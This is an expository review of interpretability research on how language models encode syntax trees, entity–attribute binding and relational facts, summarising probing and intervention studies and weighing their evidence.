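Linking each word to the next finds 48.9% of the syntax tree's links in newspaper text. The probe's squared distances can represent this chain exactly. If the first word's vector is 0, the second's is e₁, the third's is e₁ + e₂ and so on, the squared distance between two words equals how many positions apart they are in the text. A probe could therefore get a good part of its score from vectors that encode word order but no syntax.

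Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured how much the probes depend on word distance and other factors. They trained structural and polar probes on the same three models and tested them on natural text and 80,000 artificial sentences. Some of the artificial sentences had adverbs between the subject and the verb ("The mouse quickly and silently moves"). Others had one to three phrases containing nouns there ("The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves") or one clause nested inside another ("The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"). The researchers checked whether the probe's tree linked each subject to its verb.

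Accuracy fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the subject and verb were just three words apart. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. When the head was ten links from the root, the probes did no better than distances between raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference. In the nested clauses, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest in the tree but also the closest together. The probes recovered their link more often than the outer ones, so closeness mattered more than depth.

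The polar probe was especially error-prone when a noun came between the subject and the verb. With a single phrase between them, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more frequent when the two nouns had the same grammatical number or when the verb had the wrong form. They were less common with BERT-large.

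The small effect of predictability is only limited evidence that the probes find grammar rather than familiar combinations of words, because even a surprising word is one the model has seen in training. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the performance of syntactic probes doesn't carry over to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but use invented words.

### Why some relations are harder to recover

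The overall score also averages over large differences between types of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 grammatical relations separately in BERT-base and four other transformers, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. The structural probe did best on fixed combinations, such as a passive verb and its auxiliary, and worst on links between clauses. Frequency doesn't explain the gap, because the probe recovered links to adverbial clauses (as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them") far less often than links to passive auxiliaries, though the two are about equally common in the data.

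Two properties of a relation explained much more. One is the distance between its words in the text, on a logarithmic scale. The other is the diversity of its heads, for which Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If all the heads are near-synonyms, H is close to 0 even when there are many. If the similarity between any two different heads is 0, H is the ordinary entropy.

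In BERT-base, a regression on head diversity, distance and the spread of the distances explained 74% of the variance in accuracy between relations. Accuracy was 8 percentage points lower for each additional bit of head diversity. The coefficient for log distance was −0.252, so doubling all of a relation's distances would lower its expected accuracy by about 17 points. Both effects were negative and significant in all five models, whereas the diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

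The effect of head diversity is harder to reconcile with an abstract syntax tree than the effect of distance is. If a model represented "object of" in the same way for every verb, it shouldn't matter how varied the verbs are. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore interpret the effect as a measure of the limits of abstraction in these models. However, the probe may be partly responsible, because it has to fit all the heads with one matrix. It would have difficulty capturing a code that varied from verb to verb, even if the model handled each verb correctly.

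### The order in which parts of the tree appear

If a model builds a tree, it might first assemble phrases and then attach them to the main verb, or it might do both at once. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this with a structural probe for each layer, trained on a weighted average of the vectors up to that layer. For each part of the tree, it computes the UUAS at layer ℓ, called S(ℓ), and then an expected layer:

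E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If a subject phrase gains 20 points at layer 2, another 20 at layer 6 and nothing elsewhere, its expected layer is 4.

The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside subject, object and prepositional phrases had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This held for all four sentence patterns studied and suggests that BERT builds the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, the expected layers were close together.

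Word distance could also explain the order in BERT. Links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering long links. Separating the two explanations would require comparing links of the same length inside and outside phrases.

*Derivational Probing* also relates the order to the models' errors. In 1,000 sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", BERT-base chose the wrong verb form 16 times and BERT-large 17 times. When BERT-base was wrong, the main-verb links tended to form in too early a layer, and when BERT-large was wrong, in too late a layer. The paper infers that there is an optimal time for these links to form. But the errors are few, the two models show opposite patterns, and nobody moved the links to an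 earlier or later layer to see whether the errors changed.

### From a decoded tree to a represented one

A structural probe has little capacity to learn grammar itself. It is linear and receives only the difference between two token vectors, so it can use information about the words in between only if the model has already encoded it in those vectors. Hewitt and Manning accept that a more flexible probe would almost certainly parse better, but they chose a restrictive one to test a more specific claim, that tree distance is a global property of the vector space.

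The score also depends heavily on which model the vectors come from. *Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) applied a closely related probe to several text encoders. At layer 0, before any attention, the UUAS was about 55 for the language model RoBERTa and 54 for CLIP's text encoder. By layer 6 it had risen to 75 in RoBERTa but fallen to 39 in CLIP. FLAVA, which was trained to match images and text like CLIP but also to fill in masked words, reached 72. The same probe with the same training data found far more syntax in some models than in others, so it can't be supplying the trees by itself. However, the probe can already score about 54 or 55 before the model has combined any words.

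Vigneaux and colleagues ran a similar check on a RoBERTa model trained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe's UUAS was only 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. This is strong evidence against a probe that parses from word identities alone, but weaker evidence against the word-order shortcut. Linking neighbouring words would have found about half the links, so the shuffled model evidently lacked a usable code for word order as well as for syntax. A better control would be a model that encoded word order but had learned no grammar. The recurrent layer with random weights comes closer to this and scored 59.8%. By that comparison, training added about 17 points in ELMo, which has the same architecture.

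The probe's output is always a tree because the scoring procedure builds a minimum spanning tree, which it would do even if the distances were random. When the polar probe places a verb close to both the subject and an intervening noun, the procedure has to leave out some other link to avoid a loop, and the result is a well-formed but wrong parse. Even at a UUAS of 82.5, most longer sentences contain at least one error. If errors were independent, the probe would get all 19 links of a 20-word sentence right less than 3% of the time. These scores therefore support the claim that the vectors contain an approximate, linear code for tree distance that captures much more than word order, but not Hewitt and Manning's stronger conclusion that the vectors embed entire syntax trees.

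The probe's mistakes give some reason to doubt that the models use this code. The probe often goes wrong when a single noun comes between the subject and the verb, but BERT chose the right verb form in 98% of such sentences. If BERT relied on the probe's distances alone, it would probably make more errors. However, these results come from different experiments, and the probe makes fewer of these mistakes on BERT than on the other models.

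It is also unclear how a later layer would read the distances. Attention scores are inner products of queries and keys, and

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)

An attention head can compute the last term directly. To find the closest word in the tree, it would also need the second term, which in the ideal geometry is the depth of word j. The model could store depth separately, but a distance probe doesn't show that it does.

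An intervention would be better evidence than either argument. Suppose BERT has to fill in the masked verb in "The ducks near the tower in Paris [mask] to Ann". An experimenter could shift the vector at the mask, within the dimensions that B reads, until it lies one link from "Paris" and three from "ducks". If BERT uses the distances, its prediction should move from "belong" towards "belongs", and a shift of the same size in other dimensions should have less effect. The studies in this section decode syntax without intervening on it, and Vigneaux and colleagues say it is not yet proven that models use what structural probes detect. A negative result would not necessarily mean that BERT ignores the distances, because a model may use a decoded direction even when deleting it does no harm, as with the bracket-matching transformers of Sharma and colleagues.

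## How do models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

Given "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Bob live?", a model should answer "London". To do this, it has to find the link between Bob and London in the activations it computed for the first two sentences, because neither the shape of the syntax trees nor facts learned in training can supply the answer.

The vector at "London" might contain a copy of the information in "Bob". Alternatively, the vectors at "Bob" and "London" might carry matching tags.

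### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for tags in two families of language models, Pythia and LLaMA. They propose that the model adds one vector to each entity and another to its attribute. If the pairs are numbered from 0, this gives

- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0), and Paris: f_A(Paris) + b_A(0)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1), and London: f_A(London) + b_A(1)

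where f is the vector for the item itself and b is its binding identifier. To answer the question, the model looks for the attribute whose identifier has the same number as Bob's. The vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) don't have to be equal, as long as the model can recognise them as partners.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B and a slightly harder task. For example, given a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France, the model had to answer "Paris". The running example leaves out the step from "the capital city of France" to "Paris".

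The first test swapped activations between texts. Suppose a second text reads "Carol lives in Rome. Dan lives in Oslo." The experimenters replace the first text's activations at "Paris", in every layer, with those at "Rome", and leave the others unchanged. "Rome" is in the first pair of its own text, so its activations should carry the identifier that matches Alice's. As expected, the model gave the new city for Alice and the old one for Bob. When the experimenters also replaced the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol", the model gave the new city for Carol and did not clearly favor any city when asked about Alice.

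This result doesn't rule out that the model relies on position, since "Rome" now stands where "Paris" stood. These models add position information inside the attention layers, so an experimenter can change where a token appears to be without changing its residual stream. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob had almost no effect on the answers. Moving the cities slightly favoured whichever city came later, regardless of the question. Feng and Steinhardt corrected for this bias by subtracting each answer's median log probability when they computed accuracy.

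Feng and Steinhardt next tested whether the identifiers are added to the vectors. We can't observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Subtracting the first attribute's average activation over many texts from the second's should cancel out the particular cities and leave b_A(1) − b_A(0). They estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first attribute's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two identifiers. They did the same for the entities. The table gives the accuracy with respect to the original text.

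| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The attributes' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near 0 means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of identifiers restores the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. Using random vectors of the same length instead left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

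To study the identifiers' geometry, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs in LLaMA-13B the same identifier, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added various mixtures of the difference vectors to each pair. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two pairs received similar mixtures but recovered when the mixtures were far enough apart, even if they were well outside the range of the original identifiers. The identifiers therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart.

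Difference vectors taken from one task also work on others. On the capitals task, in texts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, vectors from the task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88. Vectors from sentences about which foods people like gave 0.80, and vectors from sentences about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Vectors from one-sentence biographies gave only 0.47, and random vectors gave 0.31. In both model families, the interventions were more effective in larger models.

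Models don't always use identifiers, however. In one multiple-choice task, the text listed the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review, and the correct output was the letter for the review's sentiment. The experimenters ran Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, and replaced its activations at the end of each option with those from a text in which the letters were exchanged. If the model had relied on identifiers, its answer should have stayed the same, because the words and their order were the same in both texts. The answer almost always changed, so in this task the vector at the end of "Negative" evidently contains the letter itself.

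### Reading out whole statements

If matching identifiers mark a pair, a researcher can use them to reconstruct what a text says. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) first probe each token for its lexical content. In the running example, this would identify two names and two cities. They then use the binding subspace to combine the results into propositions such as LivesIn(Bob, London).

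The method works in a closed world, with a finite list of predicates and properties. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations of the same content. The probes' outputs remained faithful to the text in three settings where the model's answers did not: prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias. Feng and colleagues infer that language models often encode a text correctly but fail to use that encoding.

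The binding subspace may not encode the relation, even though the propositions contain one. If each predicate takes its own kind of attribute, such as cities for LivesIn and occupations for WorksAs, the word "London" is enough to identify the predicate, and the subspace only has to link London to Bob.

### Order of mention

Averaging could reveal the identifiers only because the first pair receives a similar one in every text. An SAE could learn these recurring identifiers, unlike the random tags that Wattenberg and Viégas worried about.

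Models may match attributes to entities by the order in which a text mentions them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested this with lists of seven pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a query about one of the boxes. They took the vector at the box's name in the query and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, whatever their names. Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia had a similar direction.

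Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In the running example, one step at "Alice" should change the answer from "Paris" to "London". In one of their texts, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One to six steps changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These answers match the order of the list except at the third step, which gave "map" again instead of "coat". Overall, each answer's score peaked at roughly the expected number of steps, both for this relation and for five others, such as "is sold by".

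The coordinate along this direction tracks the order of mention rather than the token's position in the text. Adding filler words at the start, such as "I will find out that", moves every token to a later position without changing the order of mention. The coordinate had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high correlation with the order of mention.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that apparent position hardly matters, because Feng and Steinhardt moved tokens only after the model had computed their activations. Any information about order would already have been in the vectors and would have moved with them.

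Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes in the same order without saying that anything was in a box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). An object's coordinate correlated strongly with that of its box in the original texts, and only slightly less in the rewritten ones. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, which identifies the pairs only because the original texts mention each object next to its box.

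### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Order is a convenient identifier when a text contains two or three pairs, but models have difficulty keeping count in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of these models on ten binding tasks and the others on two. Their question was what the vector at the last token contains just before the model retrieves the answer. They distinguish three possibilities:

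- **Positional:** the vector contains the number of the group, such as "second".
- **Lexical:** it contains the name in the question, such as "Bob", and the model retrieves whatever goes with that name.
- **Reflexive:** it contains a pointer to the answer, such as "London", which works only if that word occurs in the text.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the experimenters constructed pairs of texts in which they lead to different ones. With four people instead of two, the running example becomes:

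| | Pairs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Alice–Paris, Bob–London, Carol–Rome, Dan–Oslo | Where does Dan live? |
| Second text | Bob–Paris, Alice–Rome, Carol–London, Dan–Oslo | Where does Alice live? |

The experimenters copy the last token's vector from the run on the second text into the run on the original. If the vector contains "second", the model should answer "London", the second city in the original. If it contains "Alice", the answer should be "Paris". If it contains a pointer to "Rome", the answer should be "Rome". If copying the vector has no effect, the answer remains "Oslo".

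In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the model seemed to encode position only roughly.

In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms compensate. The lexical mechanism dominates when the answer is the last item in its group, as in "Where does Bob live?", and the reflexive mechanism dominates when the answer is the first item, as in "Who lives in London?" When the answer is the middle item in a group of three, the model uses both.

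This division follows from the direction of attention. "London" can receive information about "Bob" but not the other way round, so the lexical mechanism can't use "London" to find "Bob". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Bob" into the vector at "London" in the text, then to "London" in the question, and finally to the last token.

Blocking attention gave results that fit this account. On questions that rely on the pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. On questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed items, because this mechanism needs only the word itself.

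To check that the vector contains a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose second texts whose answer didn't occur in the original. The model did not give that answer when they copied the vector in the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later.

They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) · 1{i = L} + w_ref(R) · 1{i = R}

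Here P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, N is a normal distribution centred on P, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term therefore spreads over several neighbouring groups, with a width that depends on P, while the other two terms each apply to a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's answers on a task about musicians, genres and instruments. They scored the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

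The formula scored 0.95 on average. A model that puts all the probability on group P scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. But that comparison understates how much position explains, because such a model gives neighbouring groups no probability. The spread-out positional term by itself scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Dropping the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 for questions about the last item, and dropping the reflexive term lowered it from 0.95 to 0.69 for questions about the first. Dropping either term hardly changed the score for questions about the item at the opposite end.

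The balance also shifts in long texts. As the experimenters added filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

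### Several attributes for one person

Giving a person and their attributes the same number is not enough when the person has several attributes of the same kind. Suppose the text reads "Alice was born in Rome and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Oslo and lives in London." If Rome and Paris both have Alice's number, the number doesn't distinguish the city where she lives from the city where she was born.

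*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that each attribute's vector contains an entity index and a relation index. Rome would be at (1, 1), Paris at (1, 2), Oslo at (2, 1) and London at (2, 2), like the cells of a table. To find Bob's home, the model would combine Bob's entity index with the relation index for "lives in" and retrieve the attribute from that cell.

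They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 short stories in each of five domains, such as cities and jobs. Each story described three entities and four relations. To decode the indices, they used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first reduces the activations to the few directions most closely related to the indices. In the middle layers, two to five directions were enough for a near-perfect fit. When they plotted the attributes along the first two directions, the points formed an approximate grid.

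Dai and colleagues then intervened on this subspace, using analogy questions such as "given like Alice to Paris, Bob to?", which required the model to infer the relation from the example. When they moved an attribute's vector to different points in the subspace, the model's score for that attribute was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell with distance from it. In some domains, a few cells were missing from this map, probably because two dimensions weren't enough to separate them.

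Interventions could also redirect the question. If the example is "Alice to Rome", the correct answer for Bob is "Oslo". Raising the relation index of "Rome" by one should change the answer to "London". Across all five domains, such interventions lowered the original answer's score and raised the expected answer's score. Strong disturbances within the subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbances in a random subspace had little effect.

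The subspace can also serve as a probe. Dai and colleagues compared it with propositional probes on 400 texts about people's occupations and genders, using Tulu-2-13B. The subspace probe identified the right person in 95% of texts that matched gender stereotypes and 94% of those that contradicted them. Propositional probes scored about 93% and 83%, which Dai and colleagues estimated from a bar chart. Asking the model directly gave about 100% and 56%. Results on real documents were weaker, and the indices were easier to decode from documents that resembled the training set.

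### A relation or an index?

The model marks an entity and its attribute with the same index, which represents their order in the text. "Bob" and "London", for example, each carry something like "second". Vectors from sentences about food can replace vectors from sentences about capitals, so they can't contain much about living somewhere. The index is also present when the text doesn't relate the two things at all. The model uses the relation between them only when it matches the two, a task well suited to attention.

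The model also doesn't seem to collect the pairs in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move between boxes and found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents in the last token's residual stream. This fits a model that leaves the information at the individual tokens and retrieves it when it is needed.

The cell-based code comes closer to representing a relation because one of its coordinates distinguishes being born somewhere from living there. But this coordinate could still just encode whether a relation comes first or second in the text. These stories can't be used to distinguish the two possibilities, because each domain introduces its relations in a fixed order. The stories about cities, for example, always give birthplace first and residence second.

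Three further results are relevant to this question, but none settles it. In one, Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, and the relation index mostly stayed with the relation, so the index does not encode word order within each sentence. But the first entity's attributes were still in the usual order, so the index could encode the order in which the relations were first introduced.

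Another experiment supports the idea that the coordinates encode meaning. Attributes had similar coordinates when their relations were similar, such as hating a job and disliking it. However, the sample stories also put "but" or "yet" between the groups of similar relations, which may have contributed to the effect.

A pure index should be the same in every domain, but a decoder trained on one domain often did poorly on another. Dai and colleagues improved transfer by adding a correction vector to the activations, but they computed a separate vector for each cell. Choosing the right vector therefore requires already knowing the indices that the decoder is supposed to find. They acknowledge that the corrections may contain some of this information.

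Reversing the order of the attributes in some of the texts would show whether the code represents a relation's place in that order or the relation itself. Suppose a decoder is trained on texts that mention each person's birthplace first and home second, then tested on "Alice lives in Paris and was born in Rome. Bob lives in London and was born in Oslo." It should give "Paris" a relation index of 1 if the code represents order, and 2 if it represents living somewhere.

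An intervention could then test whether the relation component encodes "second" or "lives in". An experimenter would take the component of a residence from a text in the usual order, where the residence comes second, and copy it into the example of an analogy question about the reversed text. Whether that example was "Alice to Paris" or "Alice to Rome", the model should answer "London" for Bob if the component encodes "lives in", and "Oslo" if it encodes "second".

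## Is the step from a subject to its related object a linear map?

A model has to read in its prompt that Bob lives in London, but it can complete "The capital of France is" from facts learned in training. Those facts could be encoded more simply if every country's vector relates to its capital's vector in the same way, because one fixed formula could then compute any capital's vector from its country's.

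The idea is older than transformers. In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton's linear relational embedding gave each relation its own matrix. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found a simpler pattern in word vectors that neural networks had learned from text. Many relations corresponded to adding a fixed vector, so subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding the result to "Japan" gives a point near "Tokyo". This works only if capitals differ from one another in the same way as their countries do. A matrix is more flexible because it can rotate, stretch or discard parts of the subject's vector.

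### Approximating the model with an affine map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside transformers. In "The capital of France is", let s be the vector at "France" in an early or middle layer, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "Paris". The layers in between compute o = F(s), where F also depends on the rest of the prompt. F is nonlinear, but near any given subject s₀ it is approximately

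F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed J for eight subjects, each in a prompt that listed the other seven with their answers, and averaged the results:

LRE(s) = βWs + b, with W = mean of Jᵢ and b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although the offset b makes the map affine rather than strictly linear. The local slopes are too small to account for how much o changes between subjects, so the map scales them by the factor β. For capitals, o changed about 4.2 times as much as the slopes predicted. The best single value of β for GPT-J was 2.25.

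Unlike a probe, this map involves no training on labelled data. It comes from the model's own derivatives, on prompts that express the relation.

Hernandez and colleagues scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which decoding LRE(s) gives the same top token as the full model. Causality tests the map in reverse. To change the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the experimenters add

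Δs = W†(o_Tokyo − o_Paris)

to the vector at "France", where W† is an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect. The causality score is the share of such edits after which the new answer is the model's top prediction. According to the formula for the map, Δs should also be divided by β, but the larger edit worked better. The score therefore tests the direction of the edit more than its size.

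### Which relations pass

The dataset contains 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. The scores include only facts that the model gets right. In GPT-J, 48% of the relations reached a faithfulness of at least 0.6. The table shows a selection of the relations.

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
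| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Object to broader category | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Person to native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness averaged 0.59. Setting β to 0, which leaves only the offset and so gives every subject the same answer, reduced it to 0.17. The LRE was more faithful than adding a fixed vector to s, decoding s directly, or fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. The causal edits did about as well as replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan", which Hernandez and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

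GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because faithfulness was also low (15%) for the relation between Pokémon and their evolutions, which has only 44 different answers.

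The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to use. In one test, each prompt gave a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again for the model to complete. On 11,891 prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

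### The matrix and the offset

Paccanaro and Hinton's original proposal had no offset. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether GPT-J needs one, using word pairs compiled to study analogies. On 14 morphological relations, such as a noun and its plural, the matrix alone reached a faithfulness of 90%, compared with 95% for the matrix with the offset. On the other relations, which covered word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% and 61%.

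The matrix often produced the full inflected form and not just the stem, and adding a fixed vector to s did not reproduce the morphological relations. These results suggest that the matrix does more than pass the word through, even though "walk" and "walked" probably have similar vectors. The pattern was similar in Llama-7b, including on plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, where the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, an added vector alone 45% and the full map 70%. Xia and Kalita did not test causality.

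For facts, the offset appears to hold much of the information that specifies the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) swapped the matrices between two maps in the model OLMo-3-7B, one for a country's capital and one for its largest city, while each map kept its own offset. They used 22 countries where the two cities differ and the model names both correctly. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries with either matrix. The largest-city map fell from 12 correct answers to 8 when it received the capital matrix. Neither offset alone gave any correct answers.

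The matrix seems to extract what the model knows about the country, and the offset then selects the capital or the largest city. But the matrix still depends on the prompts it came from, since the capital map gave only 6 correct answers when its matrix came from prompts about currencies. The evidence is also limited to two pairs of relations. In the second pair, an athlete's sport and playing position, exchanging the matrices changed little. Fathers and mothers would be a harder test because both answers are people's names, but the maps for those relations rarely work.

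### Specific relations or coarse properties

A map for one relation often works on another. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps did best on their own relation, but some pairs were practically interchangeable. The maps from occupations, personal characteristics and university degrees to their stereotypical gender all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map made for characteristics.

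Christ and colleagues then extended the dataset to 79 relations, many of which deliberately overlapped. The maps for relations whose answer is a country were largely interchangeable, whether the subject was a landmark, a food or a city. Other overlaps were superficial. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked for getting from an adjective to its superlative, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with something, and do not represent specific relations.

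This would explain why the maps compress so well. For 47 relations in GPT-J, the matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a small shared network that takes a vector for the relation and produces its matrix. With fewer than a million parameters, it fitted the facts better than the separate Jacobian maps did. It also produced working matrices for relations it hadn't been trained on, but only when they were close to one it had seen. The exception was arithmetic. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the network produced matrices for unseen additions and subtractions that gave the right answer 96% of the time.

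On unseen subjects, however, the network's maps for the 79 relations were right only 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer, and they beat that guess on 49 relations. Some of the errors may involve facts that GPT-J doesn't know, because the scores measure agreement with the true answer rather than with the model's. A map can also score well on some relations with little information about the individual subject.

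The overlap between country relations is weaker evidence of coarseness than it may seem. A landmark has a location and a food has an origin, so a map that returns the associated country is right in both cases. It would have to tell the relations apart only if the same subject had two different answers, as many countries do for capital and largest city. Rohweder and colleagues' test of such cases partly supports the coarse reading. The model answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries, but each map reproduced only 12 answers. Some of the errors were famous cities associated with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco. In the original dataset, 18 countries have entries for both relations, and for half of them the capital is also the largest city, so a map that returned the most prominent city would do quite well there.

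Scoring only the first token of an answer can also make a coarse map look precise. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B itself predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always outputs this token would count as faithful for those 54.

### Predicting the fit without the relation

If the maps mainly extract what is prominent about a subject, we should be able to predict which relations will fit without looking at the relations. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with what they call an entity lens. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "France is known for", with other countries in place of France, and applied them to the difference between France's vector and those of the other countries. Decoding the result ranks all tokens by how strongly the model associates them with France in particular. A relation's score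 is based on how high the model's answer ranks, such as "Paris" for the capital.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of each relation's map. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers controlled for how many subjects share each answer and how frequent the answer tokens are. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, such as people. They conclude that linear decodability depends largely on the information already available in a subject's vector, and less on the relation.

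The support for this is uneven. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector without the Jacobian predicted faithfulness better. The correlation in Qwen3 8B also varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored, and describe the main result as correlational.

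The number of possible answers still matters when it is very small or very large. A map from names to genders can succeed with only two possible answers, even though nobody is chiefly known for their gender. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have many possible answers, did much worse than the lens predicted. Some failures also come from how the model interprets the subject. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens's top associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", apparently because the model associated "Cnc" with computer-controlled machine tools.

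### In the subject's vector or in the weights

A linear fit doesn't show that the subject's vector contains the answer. Suppose three countries have perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, which contain nothing about their capitals, whose vectors are u₁, u₂ and u₃. The matrix

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + u₃e₃ᵀ

maps each country to its capital exactly, since We₁ = u₁ and so on. It is a lookup table, and all the knowledge is in the weights. Testing the map on new subjects wouldn't reveal this. The Jacobian of a linear function is the same everywhere, so even if the experimenters computed it only for the second and third countries, it would include the entry for the first.

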